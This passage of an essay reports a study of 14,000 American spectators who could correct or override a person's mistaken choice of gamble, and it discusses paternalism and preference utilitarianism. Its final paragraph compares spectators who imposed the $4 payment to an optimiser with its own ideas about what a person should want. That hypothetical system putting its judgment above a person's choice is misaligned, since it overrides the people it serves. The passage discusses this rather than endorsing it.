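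In a later American study, *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023), more than 14,000 spectators could each intervene in somebody's choice between a certain $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The experimenters removed any doubt about what this person wanted by telling the spectators that he was going to gamble because he was mistaken about the odds, and that he would take the $4 if he knew the truth. When spectators could tell him the correct odds, more than 80% did. When they could only take the gamble away, about a third did. It made little difference whether the person had miscalculated the odds or somebody had misinformed him.

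Bartling and colleagues estimate that 34% of Americans want to improve people's choices but won't restrict their freedom to choose, and that 53% care only about how well people do. Both groups may favour giving people information, which helps to explain why this remedy is popular. A preference utilitarian who counts idealised preferences would also favour it, since it lets people act on what they want when they know the facts.

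That remedy won't change Otto's mind if he already knows what the classes are like. The spectators who most resemble an optimiser with its own ideas about what Otto should want were in another part of the study. They had to choose one of the two payments for the person and couldn't let him decide. About 70% gave him the $4. The rest gave him the gamble, although they knew he wouldn't have wanted it if he had understood the odds.
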